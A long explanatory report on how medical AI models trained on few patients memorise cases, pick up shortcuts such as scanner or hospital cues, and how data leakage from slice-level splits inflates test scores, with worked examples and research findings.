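# Memorisation, Shortcuts and Reasoning in Medical AI Models Trained on Small Datasets

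## What memorising, shortcut use and reasoning mean in a medical model

Medical AI models learn from the records of past patients to answer questions about new ones. An image classifier takes a scan or photograph and returns a label such as "pneumonia". A prediction model takes measurements from a patient's record and returns a risk. A language model takes text, and often images, and writes an answer. All of them contain adjustable numbers called parameters. A modern model may have millions or billions of these, while the medical dataset it learns from covers a few dozen to a few thousand patients. Such a model can score well on its developers' data without learning anything about the disease. It may have stored individual cases, or its answers may depend on some by-product of how a hospital collects its data.

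### Training and testing

Developers train a model by giving it examples with the right answers (the labels), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters step by step until its outputs come close to those labels. Developers often start with a model already trained on general material and train it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, which is called fine-tuning. For example, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) took a network trained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned it on chest radiographs.

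A model's score on its training data means little, because the model may have memorised the examples. A model has memorised a training example if it gets it right only because that example was in the training set. Developers therefore hold back some data to test the finished model. With few patients, the held-out part is tiny, and dividing the data differently can change the score noticeably. Cross-validation reduces this problem by rotating which part is held out. In *Automated CT-Based Quantification of Pulmonary Fibrosis*, the researchers divided 92 patients into ten groups, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group once. They kept five more patients aside for a final check. All the patients came from one medical centre, so even the final check was an internal test, which uses held-out data from the same source as the training data.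 An external test uses data from a hospital, trial or period that played no part in training.

The usual score for a diagnostic model is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, as *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* sets out. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. At 0.80, the model ranks the patient with the disease higher in 80 of every 100 such pairs. The AUC doesn't show how the model arrived at its ranking.

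A model's capacity is how many different labellings of a training set it can fit. Twenty radiographs with two possible labels each can be labelled in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways, nearly all of them medically meaningless. A model that can fit all of these labellings would get a perfect training score on labels assigned by coin toss as well as on the true labels, so its perfect score on the true labels is no evidence that it has learned anything medical.

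### Why the patients are few

Labelling a CT scan takes an expert's time, which *Exploring synthetic datasets for computer-aided detection* gives as the main reason labelled imaging datasets stay small. Data on rare diseases is even harder to collect because there are few patients. Privacy also limits access to data. Health and demographic details make it easier to identify the people in a dataset, and according to *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI*, data-protection rules keep most imaging datasets private.

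A dataset with many images can still be small if they come from few patients. *Emerging Applications of Deep Learning in Bone Tumors* lists a study of osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, that used 2,305 CT images from 23 patients, about a hundred each. Neighbouring slices through one tumour are nearly identical, so the model has only 23 examples of how the disease differs from person to person.

The same arithmetic affects testing. The table lists 1,900 of those images for training and 405 for testing, but does not show whether the two sets shared patients. A record-wise split, usually called a slice-level split for scans, divides records at random. With those proportions, it would almost certainly put nearly every patient in both sets. This is a form of data leakage, which means training on information that would not be available when predicting for a new patient. A subject-wise split divides the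 data by patient, so no patient appears in both sets. *A transformer-based multi-modal fusion framework for laryngeal lesion classification* used a subject-wise split for 6,047 images from 230 patients, and kept a further 70 patients from another centre as an external test. *Review and recommendations for using artificial intelligence in intracoronary optical coherence tomography* found subject-wise splits in only 16 of 39 papers on imaging of the coronary arteries.

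### Four routes to "pneumonia"

In an invented case, a man of sixty comes to hospital with a cough and fever. His chest radiograph shows a white patch, or opacity, in the lower right lung, and the dataset's label is "pneumonia". A model given the image and the referral note could reach that label in at least four ways.

The model could recall the patient. Suppose the training set includes his radiograph from the previous day, also labelled "pneumonia". The model can link the two images through example-specific features, which are details unique to one record that let a model memorise it, such as a particular surgical clip. It can also learn something more general about the man, such as the shape of his ribcage, and associate the diagnosis with him. Identity confounding means predicting a diagnosis by recognising whose record it is.

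A model could use a cue from the hospital. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a metal token that appears on one hospital's radiographs and so identifies the hospital. The token is a shortcut feature because it predicts the label in the collected data but not reliably elsewhere. How well it predicts the label depends on how common the disease is at each site. For example, hospital A might supply 1,000 radiographs, 300 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B 1,000 with only 10. A rule that gives every image from A a high score and every image from B a low one uses no information from the lungs. It still has an AUC of 0.78, counting ties as half, because 97% of the images with pneumonia come from A and 59% of those without it come from B. With real data from two American hospital systems, Zech and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.861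 from a rule of this kind.

The model could apply a learned association. "Cough and fever" often occurs near "pneumonia" in medical text, so a model can answer "pneumonia" from those words without using the radiograph. This is pattern matching, which means answering from learned associations between surface features and labels or answers. Unlike the metal token, this association has medical content and will often give the right answer at other hospitals, though it fails for a patient with a cough, a fever and clear lungs.

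Or the model could combine the findings. The opacity, fever and cough together support pneumonia. Without the opacity, the case for pneumonia would be weaker. If the patient had swollen legs and an enlarged heart instead of a fever, fluid from heart failure would be the better explanation. The model's answer then depends on core features, which belong to the disease itself and should mean the same thing in any hospital.

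All four give the same output on the original case. They come apart only when something changes:

| Route | New patient, same hospital | New patient, other hospital | Same case without the opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the patient | No better than guessing | No better than guessing | Probably still "pneumonia" |
| Hospital cue | Often right | Unreliable | Still "pneumonia" |
| "Cough and fever" | Often right | Often right | Still "pneumonia" |
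| Combining findings | Often right | Often right | Answer changes |

An internal test with a subject-wise split covers only the "same hospital" column, so it can expose only recall. With a record-wise split, it may not expose even that. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the general problem with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned location rather than shape. Both rules fit the training data and the internal test equally well, so no amount of testing on similar images could have shown which one the network had learned.

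An external test does better, but "cough and fever" still looks like a combination of findings in that test. A smaller model is not a general cure either. It may lack the capacity to memorise many patients, but it can still pick up a metal token, which takes very little capacity. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, expect a shallow, low-capacity network to learn only surface relationships, so they use such networks to detect shortcuts.

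### The dispute over "reasoning"

The last column of the table suggests a testable definition of reasoning, which this report uses from here on. Reasoning is behaviour in which the answer changes when medically relevant facts change, stays the same when irrelevant ones change, and follows this pattern even for unfamiliar combinations of facts. The last condition is needed because a model could otherwise pass by having seen every common variant of a case in training.

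*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) states two of these conditions mathematically. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. If an edit leaves the logic of the text intact, the distance between the probabilities before and after the edit should be at most some small number ε. For example, suppose a model must answer yes or no to whether a patient has pneumonia, and changing the patient's job from teacher to plumber moves the probability of "yes" from 0.80 to 0.65. The distance is 0.15, and for a perfectly stable model it would be 0. If a conclusion follows from the stated facts by a rule of inference, the model should also give that conclusion a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is small, and this should remain true after edits that preserve the logic.

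Højer does not accept that a model which passed would be reasoning. Training rewards a model for matching the statistics of its text, and nothing in that objective enforces logic. On this view, any consistency is a regularity absorbed from the data, and "inference" is a better word than "reasoning". *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) compares a language model to a student who has seen many worked examples and can solve a new problem in the same format. Both objections are about how a model reaches its answer. Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, make the same distinction in medicine between a reasoning outcome, which is the conclusion, and reasoning behaviour, which is the flow of logic leading to it. They complain that most work on medical language models measures only the outcome.

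The objection is strong against anyone who infers reasoning from a high score, but weaker against a definition based on behaviour, which makes no claim about understanding. Højer's argument that training does not guarantee consistency also does not show how consistent any particular model is, which only tests can establish. Examiners of doctors face a similar problem. *Dual processing theory and expertsʼ reasoning* points out that nobody can observe a physician's thoughts directly, so assessors must always infer the reasoning from what the physician does.

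Physicians do a great deal of pattern recognition. A doctor who sees a thin, trembling, sweating patient with bulging eyes and a swollen neck thinks of an overactive thyroid at once. Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, describe how doctors match a patient either to an earlier patient they remember or to a prototype built up from many. Clinicians in the studies reviewed in that paper thought of a few possible diagnoses within seconds to minutes and were usually right. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, report that radiologists detected abnormalities with about 70% accuracy after 200 milliseconds, which leaves no time for deliberate reasoning.

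Doctors also think more slowly, forming a hypothesis early and then looking for findings that would confirm or refute it. Schmidt and Mamede note that medical students do the same, but that experts form better hypotheses because they have more knowledge to draw on. Much of that knowledge consists of "illness scripts", mental scenarios that link the conditions under which a disease arises to its course and its signs. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes expertise as moving between quick recognition and deliberate checking, and finds that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as mental biases do.

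So pattern matching is not an error in itself. A doctor who remembers a similar patient is using findings that the two people share, whereas a model that recalls the same patient may be using his ribs. But doctors can also fail to meet the definition given above. In an experiment that Caddick and colleagues recount, family medicine residents practised reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), each with a short description of the patient. When a later case shared an irrelevant detail with a practice case, such as the patient's job, the residents were more likely to repeat the earlier diagnosis, which was now wrong.

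*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) reports something similar outside medicine, in a test of 142 people and 46 language models on everyday problems. Both groups correctly answered that soup on the stove gets warmer when someone turns the stove on. Both did badly when the soup was on the table, where the better of the two offered answers was "colder". People averaged 71% correct. Disturbing the activity of artificial neurons inside the models showed that neurons sensitive to specific content did more to make the models' answers resemble human ones than neurons sensitive to abstract structure. The evidence for people is only behavioural, and none of the problems was clinical. Among the strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above the human average, but they resembled people less, so human-like lapses are evidently not a fixed property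 of language models.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) makes the opposite claim, that current models have moved beyond superficial pattern matching. Ten models, among them GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, diagnosed up to 300 patients from a South African hospital and justified each diagnosis. A jury of three language models scored the diagnoses and the justifications, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.85. The researchers conclude that this rules out superficial pattern matching, but a model that had matched a pattern could still write a fitting justification for its answer. The jury also compared outputs with the reference diagnosis without seeing the patient's file, and the study did not test whether changing a fact in a case would change the diagnosis accordingly. The models' diagnoses were more accurate than those the hospital's own wards had recorded, and that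 finding holds whatever process produced them.

"Reasoning" is a loose term for what an image classifier does, since it returns a label without an argument. A fairer question is whether it infers disease from core features, as intended. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) refer to a classifier's reasoning in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, but they check something close to this, namely whether its evidence lies in the lungs or in the surrounding frame, and whether that evidence stays the same under harmless changes to the image. The intended inference need not be one that a radiologist would make. Geirhos and colleagues remark that in medicine one may want a model to improve on human performance, and a sign of disease that no radiologist uses would still be a core feature if it also indicated disease in other hospitals.

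For a language model, the question is whether the answer follows from the facts of the case. The model's written explanation cannot settle this, because a good explanation may not be faithful to the computation that produced the answer, a distinction that *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* recognises. A more direct check is to edit the case. If the radiograph is changed to a clear one while the cough and fever remain, a model whose answer follows from the facts should become less sure of pneumonia. It should not become less sure if only the patient's job is changed.

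## Why large models memorise when patients are few

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether large networks can fit random labels. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave every training image a random label. They then trained standard image networks on it with the usual settings. A photograph of a cat was as likely to be labelled "truck" as "cat", so there was no relationship between images and labels to learn.

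One of the networks, a version of Inception with about 1.6 million parameters, still matched 100% of the random training labels. It scored 9.78% on new images, about what guessing would give with ten classes. When trained on the true labels, the same network scored between 86% and 89% on new images, but its training score was also 100%, so the training score alone could not show which version would work on new images.

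The networks could even fit images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 categories, a bigger version of Inception matched 95.2% of about a million random labels. Regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits its data, only lowered this to about 90%. None of these images was medical, but researchers have since run the same kind of test on brain scans with random diagnoses.

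A model needs very little capacity to memorise a small number of patients. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n examples, where d is the number of input values in each. For 200 patients with one 224 × 224 pixel radiograph each, that is 400 + 50,176 = 50,576 parameters. Image networks commonly have millions, so they will rarely have too few to memorise 200 patients.

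Nor does the standard theory guarantee much at this size. It measures capacity by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best model of a given type can match labels assigned by coin toss, on average. The value is close to 0 if such models match random labels only by luck, and 1 if they can match all of them. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the resulting bound for a two-class problem with m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

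true error ≤ training error + Rademacher complexity + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2m).

For a network that can fit any labels, the middle term is about 1, so the bound allows an error rate above 100% and guarantees nothing. The last term is also large when patients are few. With 200 patients and 95% confidence it is 0.29, so even for a model with no ability to memorise, the bound only guarantees an error rate no more than 29 percentage points above the training error. It would take 20,000 patients to reduce this to 3 points. These are worst-case limits, and real models usually do better, but a developer with 200 patients can't rely on the theory to rule out memorisation.

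### Why memorising can help

Random labels show that a network is able to memorise. To find out whether it has memorised a particular example, Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a score:

mem(i) = P(correct on example i when trained with it) − P(correct on example i when trained without it).

The probabilities are over repeated training runs, because training involves chance. Suppose 100 models trained with a certain patient's scan all label it correctly, and 30 of 100 models trained without it also do. The score is 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70. Feldman counts a label as memorised if the score exceeds some fixed value, such as 0.5. The average score over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new examples from the same source. A model that scores 100% on its training patients and 80% on new ones therefore has an average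 memorisation score of about 0.20.

Feldman used the score to argue that memorising is sometimes necessary for good accuracy. Most datasets contain a few common kinds of example and a "long tail" of rare ones. A hospital's pneumonia cases might include hundreds of ordinary bacterial infections and a single case caused by an unusual fungus. If nothing in the other cases helps the model to label the fungal one, the model can label it correctly only by memorising it. Memorising the case improves accuracy on future patients if about one patient in n has the fungus, where n is the size of the training set, because more such patients will probably appear. It has no benefit if the case never recurs. These two situations can't be distinguished from a single example, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise both kinds of case.

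Failing to memorise can raise a model's error rate substantially. Feldman considered 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is one-third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples would be the only ones of their kind. An algorithm that failed to fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

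The argument assumes that what a model stores about one case helps it with similar cases. That would be true if the model stored the appearance of the fungal infection, but if it recognised the patient by a surgical clip, what it stored would not help it diagnose the next patient with the infection.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on photographs. Retraining a network once for every deleted example would have taken far too long, so they trained 2,000 networks on random 70% portions of ImageNet. They scored each training image by how much more accurately networks classified it when it was in their training data than when it was not. About 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. That difference is small,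 and matching individual training and test images gave better evidence. For 1,462 test images (2.9%), accuracy depended noticeably on particular memorised training images, and in 1,298 of these cases on just one. The matched images usually looked alike, as the theory predicts.

More recent theory links how much a model must memorise to the size of its dataset. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) measures memorisation as the number of bits a model retains about its training examples beyond the general pattern they come from. In one of its problems, distinguishing members of a single cluster from background noise, any reasonably accurate method must memorise on the order of d/n bits, where d is the number of values per example and n the number of examples. Ten times as many examples reduce the requirement to a tenth, and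 for this problem collecting more data is the only way to memorise less without losing accuracy. In another problem, each extra example reduces the requirement by a factor of four. Real scans do not form such tidy clusters, so these rates do not transfer to medicine. But the result shows that heavy memorisation with few examples need not be a defect of neural networks, since here every accurate method must memorise.

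If rare cases depend on memorisation, preventing it should reduce accuracy on them most. Privacy-preserving training prevents memorisation by limiting how much any one record can affect the model. Feldman cites networks for reading house numbers in photographs that scored 92.8% with ordinary training and 82.7% with privacy protection. According to *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026), atypical examples are particularly sensitive to this training because a model recognises them through memorised noise. In a hospital, the patients at risk would be those with unusual forms of a disease. Memorising such cases may also help a model with new combinations of rare features, according to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025).

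### The rule with the fewest exceptions

In Feldman's account, the model has a sound general rule and memorises the examples that the rule does not cover. The problem is worse when the general rule is a shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied two sets of photographs with a built-in shortcut. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can classify the bird from the background. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, and few of the blond people are men. The researchers gave the rare groups extra weight in training so that every group counted equally, and recorded the highest error rate of any group.

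On CelebA, the smallest network failed to fit all the training images and had a worst-group error of 25.6% on new images. As the researchers widened the network, its training error fell to zero and its average test error also fell, but its worst-group error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model that fitted all its training data did better than 42.4%.

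To find the cause, Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 examples, each with 100 core values and 100 shortcut values. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of examples, and the core values were much noisier, with a variance of 100 compared with 1 for the shortcut values. As with the photographs, large models did worse, with a worst-group error of about 55% for very large models and 28.5% for the best small one. Large models did better than small ones when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise or made it agree with the label only half the time. Large models also did worse only when the shortcut was at least as clear a signal as the core feature.

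Their explanation is based on how many examples a large model must memorise. Such a model can fit all its training data in many ways. If it uses the shortcut, it must memorise the examples where the shortcut is wrong, and if it uses the core feature, it must memorise those where noise makes that feature misleading. When the shortcut is less noisy than the core feature and exceptions to it are rare, using the shortcut leaves fewer examples to memorise.

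Nothing in the training procedure counts memorised examples directly. In the linear version that Sagawa and colleagues analyse, training ends on the solution with the smallest weights, and memorising an example adds to the weights. Let n be the number of training examples, of which n_min are exceptions to the shortcut. The squared size of the weights is then

- at most a constant plus a multiple of n_min for some model that uses the shortcut without the core feature;
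- at least a multiple of n for any model that uses the core feature without the shortcut.

If n_min is small enough compared with n, the shortcut solution has the smaller weights. A proof based on this shows that a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds, which is worse than guessing. It also shows that a model that cannot memorise can have a worst-group error below a quarter.

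The theorem requires that the shortcut hold for at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples and that there be at least 100 exceptions, so the training set needs more than 200,000 examples. The simulations produced the same behaviour with 3,000 examples and a shortcut that held for 90% of them. The mechanism therefore evidently works outside the theorem's conditions, but there is no proof that it works for a dataset of 200 patients.

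If the outcome depends on the number of exceptions, discarding examples that follow the shortcut should help. Sagawa and colleagues discarded images at random until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the CelebA data. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data, and their average errors were almost the same. Giving extra weight to the rare groups had not produced this improvement in large models, because a model that fits every example reaches the same solution whatever the weights. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) later proved that discarding majority examples improves performance on the minority group in a simplified two-group regression model.

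### How memorised exceptions keep a model from the disease

Sagawa and colleagues compared finished solutions. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, followed what happens during training. In their model, each example has a label y, equal to +1 or −1, and three kinds of input:

- a core feature, which varies around y;
- a shortcut feature, which varies around a second value a, also +1 or −1;
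- d example-specific features, which are random numbers unrelated to both.

In a medical version, the core feature would be a lesion, the shortcut would be the scanner, and the example-specific features would be the exact noise pattern in one scan. The values a and y agree with probability ρ in training, but only half the time in testing. A factor γ strengthens the shortcut, so the model learns it sooner. The researchers set ρ to 0.9 and γ to 5 and trained the model with and without example-specific features.

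In both runs, the model learned the shortcut first and was soon right about the 90% of examples that follow it. Training works by correcting the remaining errors, which were now all among the exceptions. In the run without example-specific features, only the core feature could correct them, so the model shifted its weight to that feature and ended up right about new examples of every kind.

With example-specific features, the model could correct each exception using that example's own random numbers. It still removed all the training error, but with little use of the core feature. Once no errors were left, nothing pushed the weights further towards the core feature. The model kept following the shortcut on new examples and failed on new exceptions.

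The first stage has separate theoretical support. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, early in training, a simplified network learns a shortcut faster than the core feature if the shortcut is common and is the stronger of the two.

Bayat and colleagues also state their result as a theorem about a linear model. As the example-specific features shrink to nothing, the probability that the model's answer on a new example equals y approaches 1. If those features stay above some minimum size, the probability that the answer equals a approaches 1 instead. The model fits the training data perfectly in both cases, but in the second its accuracy in testing falls to 50%, because a agrees with y only half the time there. The theorem requires only that ρ be above 0.501, so it applies even when the shortcut is barely better than chance in training.

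The proof gets this result by assuming that the training set grows without limit, whereas most medical datasets are small. It also requires the strength of the shortcut, γ, to be much greater than σ√(d/m), where σ is the size of the example-specific features and m is the number of training examples that follow the shortcut. This condition is harder to meet with fewer patients. With d = 50,000 and m = 190, the square root is about 16, so the shortcut would have to be far more than 16 times as strong as the noise in a single feature. The proof also applies to linear models, and medical image networks are not linear. Finally, it treats the core feature as free of noise, so that this feature classifies every patient correctly, which few signs of disease do.

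Experiments on real networks agree with parts of this account. Bayat and colleagues found higher memorisation scores for waterbirds on land than for waterbirds on water, and they designed a training method to reduce those scores. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports results for ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on the same photographs. Its accuracy fell from 97.3% on the training images to 97.0% on new ones for landbirds on land, and from 47.8% to 35.7% for landbirds on water. By Feldman's result, the 12-point gap implies much more memorisation than the 0.3-point gap.

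They then switched off up to three of the network's neurons, choosing those with the largest influence or the largest weights. Training accuracy changed by as much as 12 points on the rare groups and at most 2.2 points on the common groups, while test accuracy on the rare groups stayed fairly stable. We would expect this if those neurons stored memorised exceptions. However, both theorems assume that the network fits its training data perfectly, and this one fitted fewer than half of the training images of landbirds on water.

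### An invented case of 200 patients

In an invented example, a hospital has scans from 200 patients, 100 with a disease and 100 without. Scanner X took the scans of 95 patients with the disease and 5 without it, perhaps because it is in the ward that treats the disease. Scanner Y took the rest. A lesion is visible in 85 of the patients with the disease, and 15 of those without it have something that looks the same. Diagnosing by scanner alone would therefore be correct for 95% of patients, and diagnosing by the apparent lesion alone would be correct for 85%.

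A model could follow either rule and memorise the patients that the rule gets wrong. If it recognises those patients from noise unique to each scan, memorising them does not change its predictions for anyone else.

| | Scanner rule | Lesion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients left to memorise | 10 | 30 |
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Average memorisation score | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy on an internal test | About 95% | About 85% |
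| Accuracy where scanner and disease are unrelated | About 50% | About 85% |

On the hospital's own data, the scanner rule is better in every respect, including memorisation. Each memorised patient has a memorisation score of 1 and everyone else has 0, so the average is 10/200 with the scanner rule and 30/200 with the other rule. These averages match the gaps between training and internal test accuracy. A developer who took a small gap as a sign of sound learning would pick the scanner model.

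A model could also use both features. If the two features' errors are independent, the scanner is right about 77% of the time when it and the lesion disagree. The most accurate way to combine them is therefore to follow the scanner in every case, so adding the lesion would change the model's confidence but none of its answers. In the example that Bayat and colleagues analysed, the core feature could explain every patient, so removing the example-specific features was enough to make the model learn it. Here the lesion is wrong for 30 patients, so a model that could not memorise any patients could still rely on the scanner. Memorisation makes the problem harder to see because it removes the ten training errors that might have led someone to check which scanner was used for those patients.

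Discarding patients until the groups are balanced would break the link with the scanner, but it would leave only 20 patients, five with and five without the disease from each scanner. With so few patients, chance agreement becomes a serious problem. A yes-or-no feature unrelated to the disease has a probability of about 0.0013 of matching the diagnosis in at least 17 of the 20 patients, which would make it as good a predictor as the lesion. Among 1,000 such features, about one would be expected to match this well. With 200 patients, 85% agreement by chance is extremely unlikely. Sagawa and colleagues could discard over 96% of a large photograph collection and still have enough images, but a small hospital dataset would be left with too few patients.

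### Why large models can still generalise

Large models routinely fit their training data perfectly and still work on new data. Zhang and colleagues' network could memorise any labels, including random ones, yet it scored up to 89% on new images when trained on the true labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the random-label result shows that architecture alone can't explain when deep networks generalise, not that they are unable to.

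Theorists still have no accepted explanation for this "benign interpolation", in which a model fits its training data perfectly, noise included, without doing badly on new data. Many propose that, among the models that fit, training favours simple ones. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that this proposal gets its credibility from a classical theorem about a different kind of simplicity. That theorem connects good generalisation with the low capacity of a whole class of models. In the newer accounts, an individual model counts as simple if, for example, it has small weights, and no theorem connects that kind of simplicity with generalisation.

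A small regression experiment by Bayat and colleagues shows that memorisation can either help or harm a model's predictions. They trained models on points scattered around a curve, again with example-specific features. When those features were weak, the model learned the curve and used them only to fit the scatter, so it predicted new points well. When they were ten times stronger, the model only partly learned the curve and fitted the rest by memorising. Without example-specific features, the model bent its curve to pass through every training point and predicted new points badly. Memorisation was therefore harmless, or even useful, when it fitted scatter that no general rule could have explained.

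The objection also concerns performance on data from the same source. Classical theory assumes that training and test examples come from one distribution, and Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the puzzle keeps this assumption. The scanner model above counts as benign interpolation by that standard, because it fits all 200 patients and is right about 95% of new ones, as long as they come from the same hospital.

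*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves that relying on a shortcut can improve a model's internal test result. The paper divides each input into a core part, such as a boat, and a shortcut part, such as the blue water behind it. To measure shortcut use, the researchers replace the boat with something unrelated and check whether the model's output still follows the original label. Linear regression with more examples than input values, and no regularisation, shows no shortcut use on average. Regularisation, which keeps the weights small, at first reduces the internal test error but also introduces shortcut use. With enough data, the internal test error is lowest at a regularisation strength where shortcut use is still rising. A developer who tunes a model for the best internal score would therefore increase its reliance on the shortcut.

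Large models can behave as if they were regularised even without explicit regularisation. Bombari and Mondelli show that a very wide network with only its last layer trained gives almost the same answers as regularised linear regression. The strength of this built-in regularisation is proportional to the number of input values divided by the number of examples, so halving the examples doubles it. Shortcut use rises with regularisation only up to a point, so having fewer patients does not always make a model rely more on a shortcut. The result explains how a large model can depend on a shortcut without memorising any patients.

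The evidence that bigger models are worse is mixed. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the size of several image and language networks without giving rare groups extra weight. Larger models never did worse on the worst group, and larger pre-trained models consistently did better on Waterbirds. This is compatible with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that models of every size did poorly on the worst group when trained without extra weights. It is also a further reason not to rely on a smaller network. Larger pre-trained models may not help as much in radiology, because the everyday photographs used for pre-training probably include many birds but no lung opacities.

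Suppressing memorisation is not a reliable defence either. Becker and colleagues gave each training image a fixed random label, one of 100,000 in the ImageNet experiments, and added a small extra layer to predict it from the network's internal representation. The rest of the network learned only from the true labels. By the end of training on ImageNet, the extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels, so the representation held details of individual images. When the researchers penalised the network for holding such details, test accuracy on the full ImageNet dataset rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. The penalty did not improve accuracy on small portions of ImageNet, where memorisation was strongest, and it lowered test accuracy on the smaller CIFAR-100 dataset.

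Their proposed explanation is that features shared by a few training images may be accidents of the sample. A network that cannot memorise has to rely on these features, whereas a memorised image can help with a new one that resembles it. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments did not identify the accidental features. If the explanation is right, a model trained on a few dozen patients could do worse when prevented from memorising them, because the only general rules it can learn may be ones that hold by chance.

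## Models that recognise the patient instead of the disease

Splitting a dataset by record can hide memorisation, because the held-out records may come from patients the model trained on. The risk is greatest when one patient has many records, such as dozens of slices from one scan or hundreds of two-second segments from one EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity).

Suppose a woman with Alzheimer's disease has a brain scan, and the developers take eight slices from it. The error then happens in four steps:

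1. The developers use a record-wise split, which puts six of her slices in the training set and two in the test set.
2. In training, the model has to label her six slices "Alzheimer's". Any feature that distinguishes her from the other patients will do, such as the pattern of folds in her brain.
3. In testing, the model receives her other two slices, which show much the same folds.
4. The model returns the label it learned for her, and the developers count two correct diagnoses.

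The model would have done equally well if the patient had been healthy, because it only had to recognise her. This is called identity confounding, and a random split makes it possible by almost guaranteeing that slices from the same patient end up in both the training and test sets. If the developers hold out a fifth of all slices, the probability that none of the patient's seven other slices are in the training set with a given test slice held out is about 0.2^7, or 1 in 78,000.

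Training also favours recognising people. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large model tends to learn the rule that leaves the fewest exceptions to memorise. If each person has one fixed diagnosis, a rule that links people to diagnoses has no exceptions, while most signs of disease have some. The gap between training and test scores that usually reveals memorisation also disappears, because a person's anatomy recurs in all of that person's records.

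### Brain scans with real and random diagnoses

*Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues, 2021) measured how much a slice-level split inflates accuracy. The researchers took brain scans from public collections and one Italian hospital, and selected the eight most informative slices from each person's scan. They fine-tuned three networks based on standard designs (two on VGG16 and one on ResNet-18) to distinguish patients with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people. They trained and tested every network twice by cross-validation, once with a subject-wise split and once with a slice-level split.

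Half of the people in each dataset were patients, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The ranges below cover the three networks' accuracy on test slices.

| Dataset | People | Subject-wise split | Slice-level split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's (OASIS) | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Alzheimer's (ADNI) | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| Alzheimer's (small samples of OASIS) | 34 | 54–57% | 99% |
| Parkinson's (PPMI) | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% |
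| Parkinson's (Versilia hospital) | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% |
| OASIS with random diagnoses | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% |

The small Alzheimer's datasets were ten random samples of 34 people from the OASIS group, which makes the effect of size easy to see. The slice-level split inflated accuracy by 28 to 31 percentage points with 200 people and by 41 to 45 points with 34. The inflation grew mostly because the subject-wise score fell by about 12 points on average, as the networks had fewer people to learn from. The slice-level score rose by 2 or 3 points, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that 34 people were slightly better than 200.

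The inflation depends on more than dataset size. Scores on the larger Parkinson's dataset were inflated by 44 to 47 points, as much as in the small Alzheimer's samples. Slice-level scores were above 92% on every dataset, so the inflation was largest where the networks had learned least about the disease.

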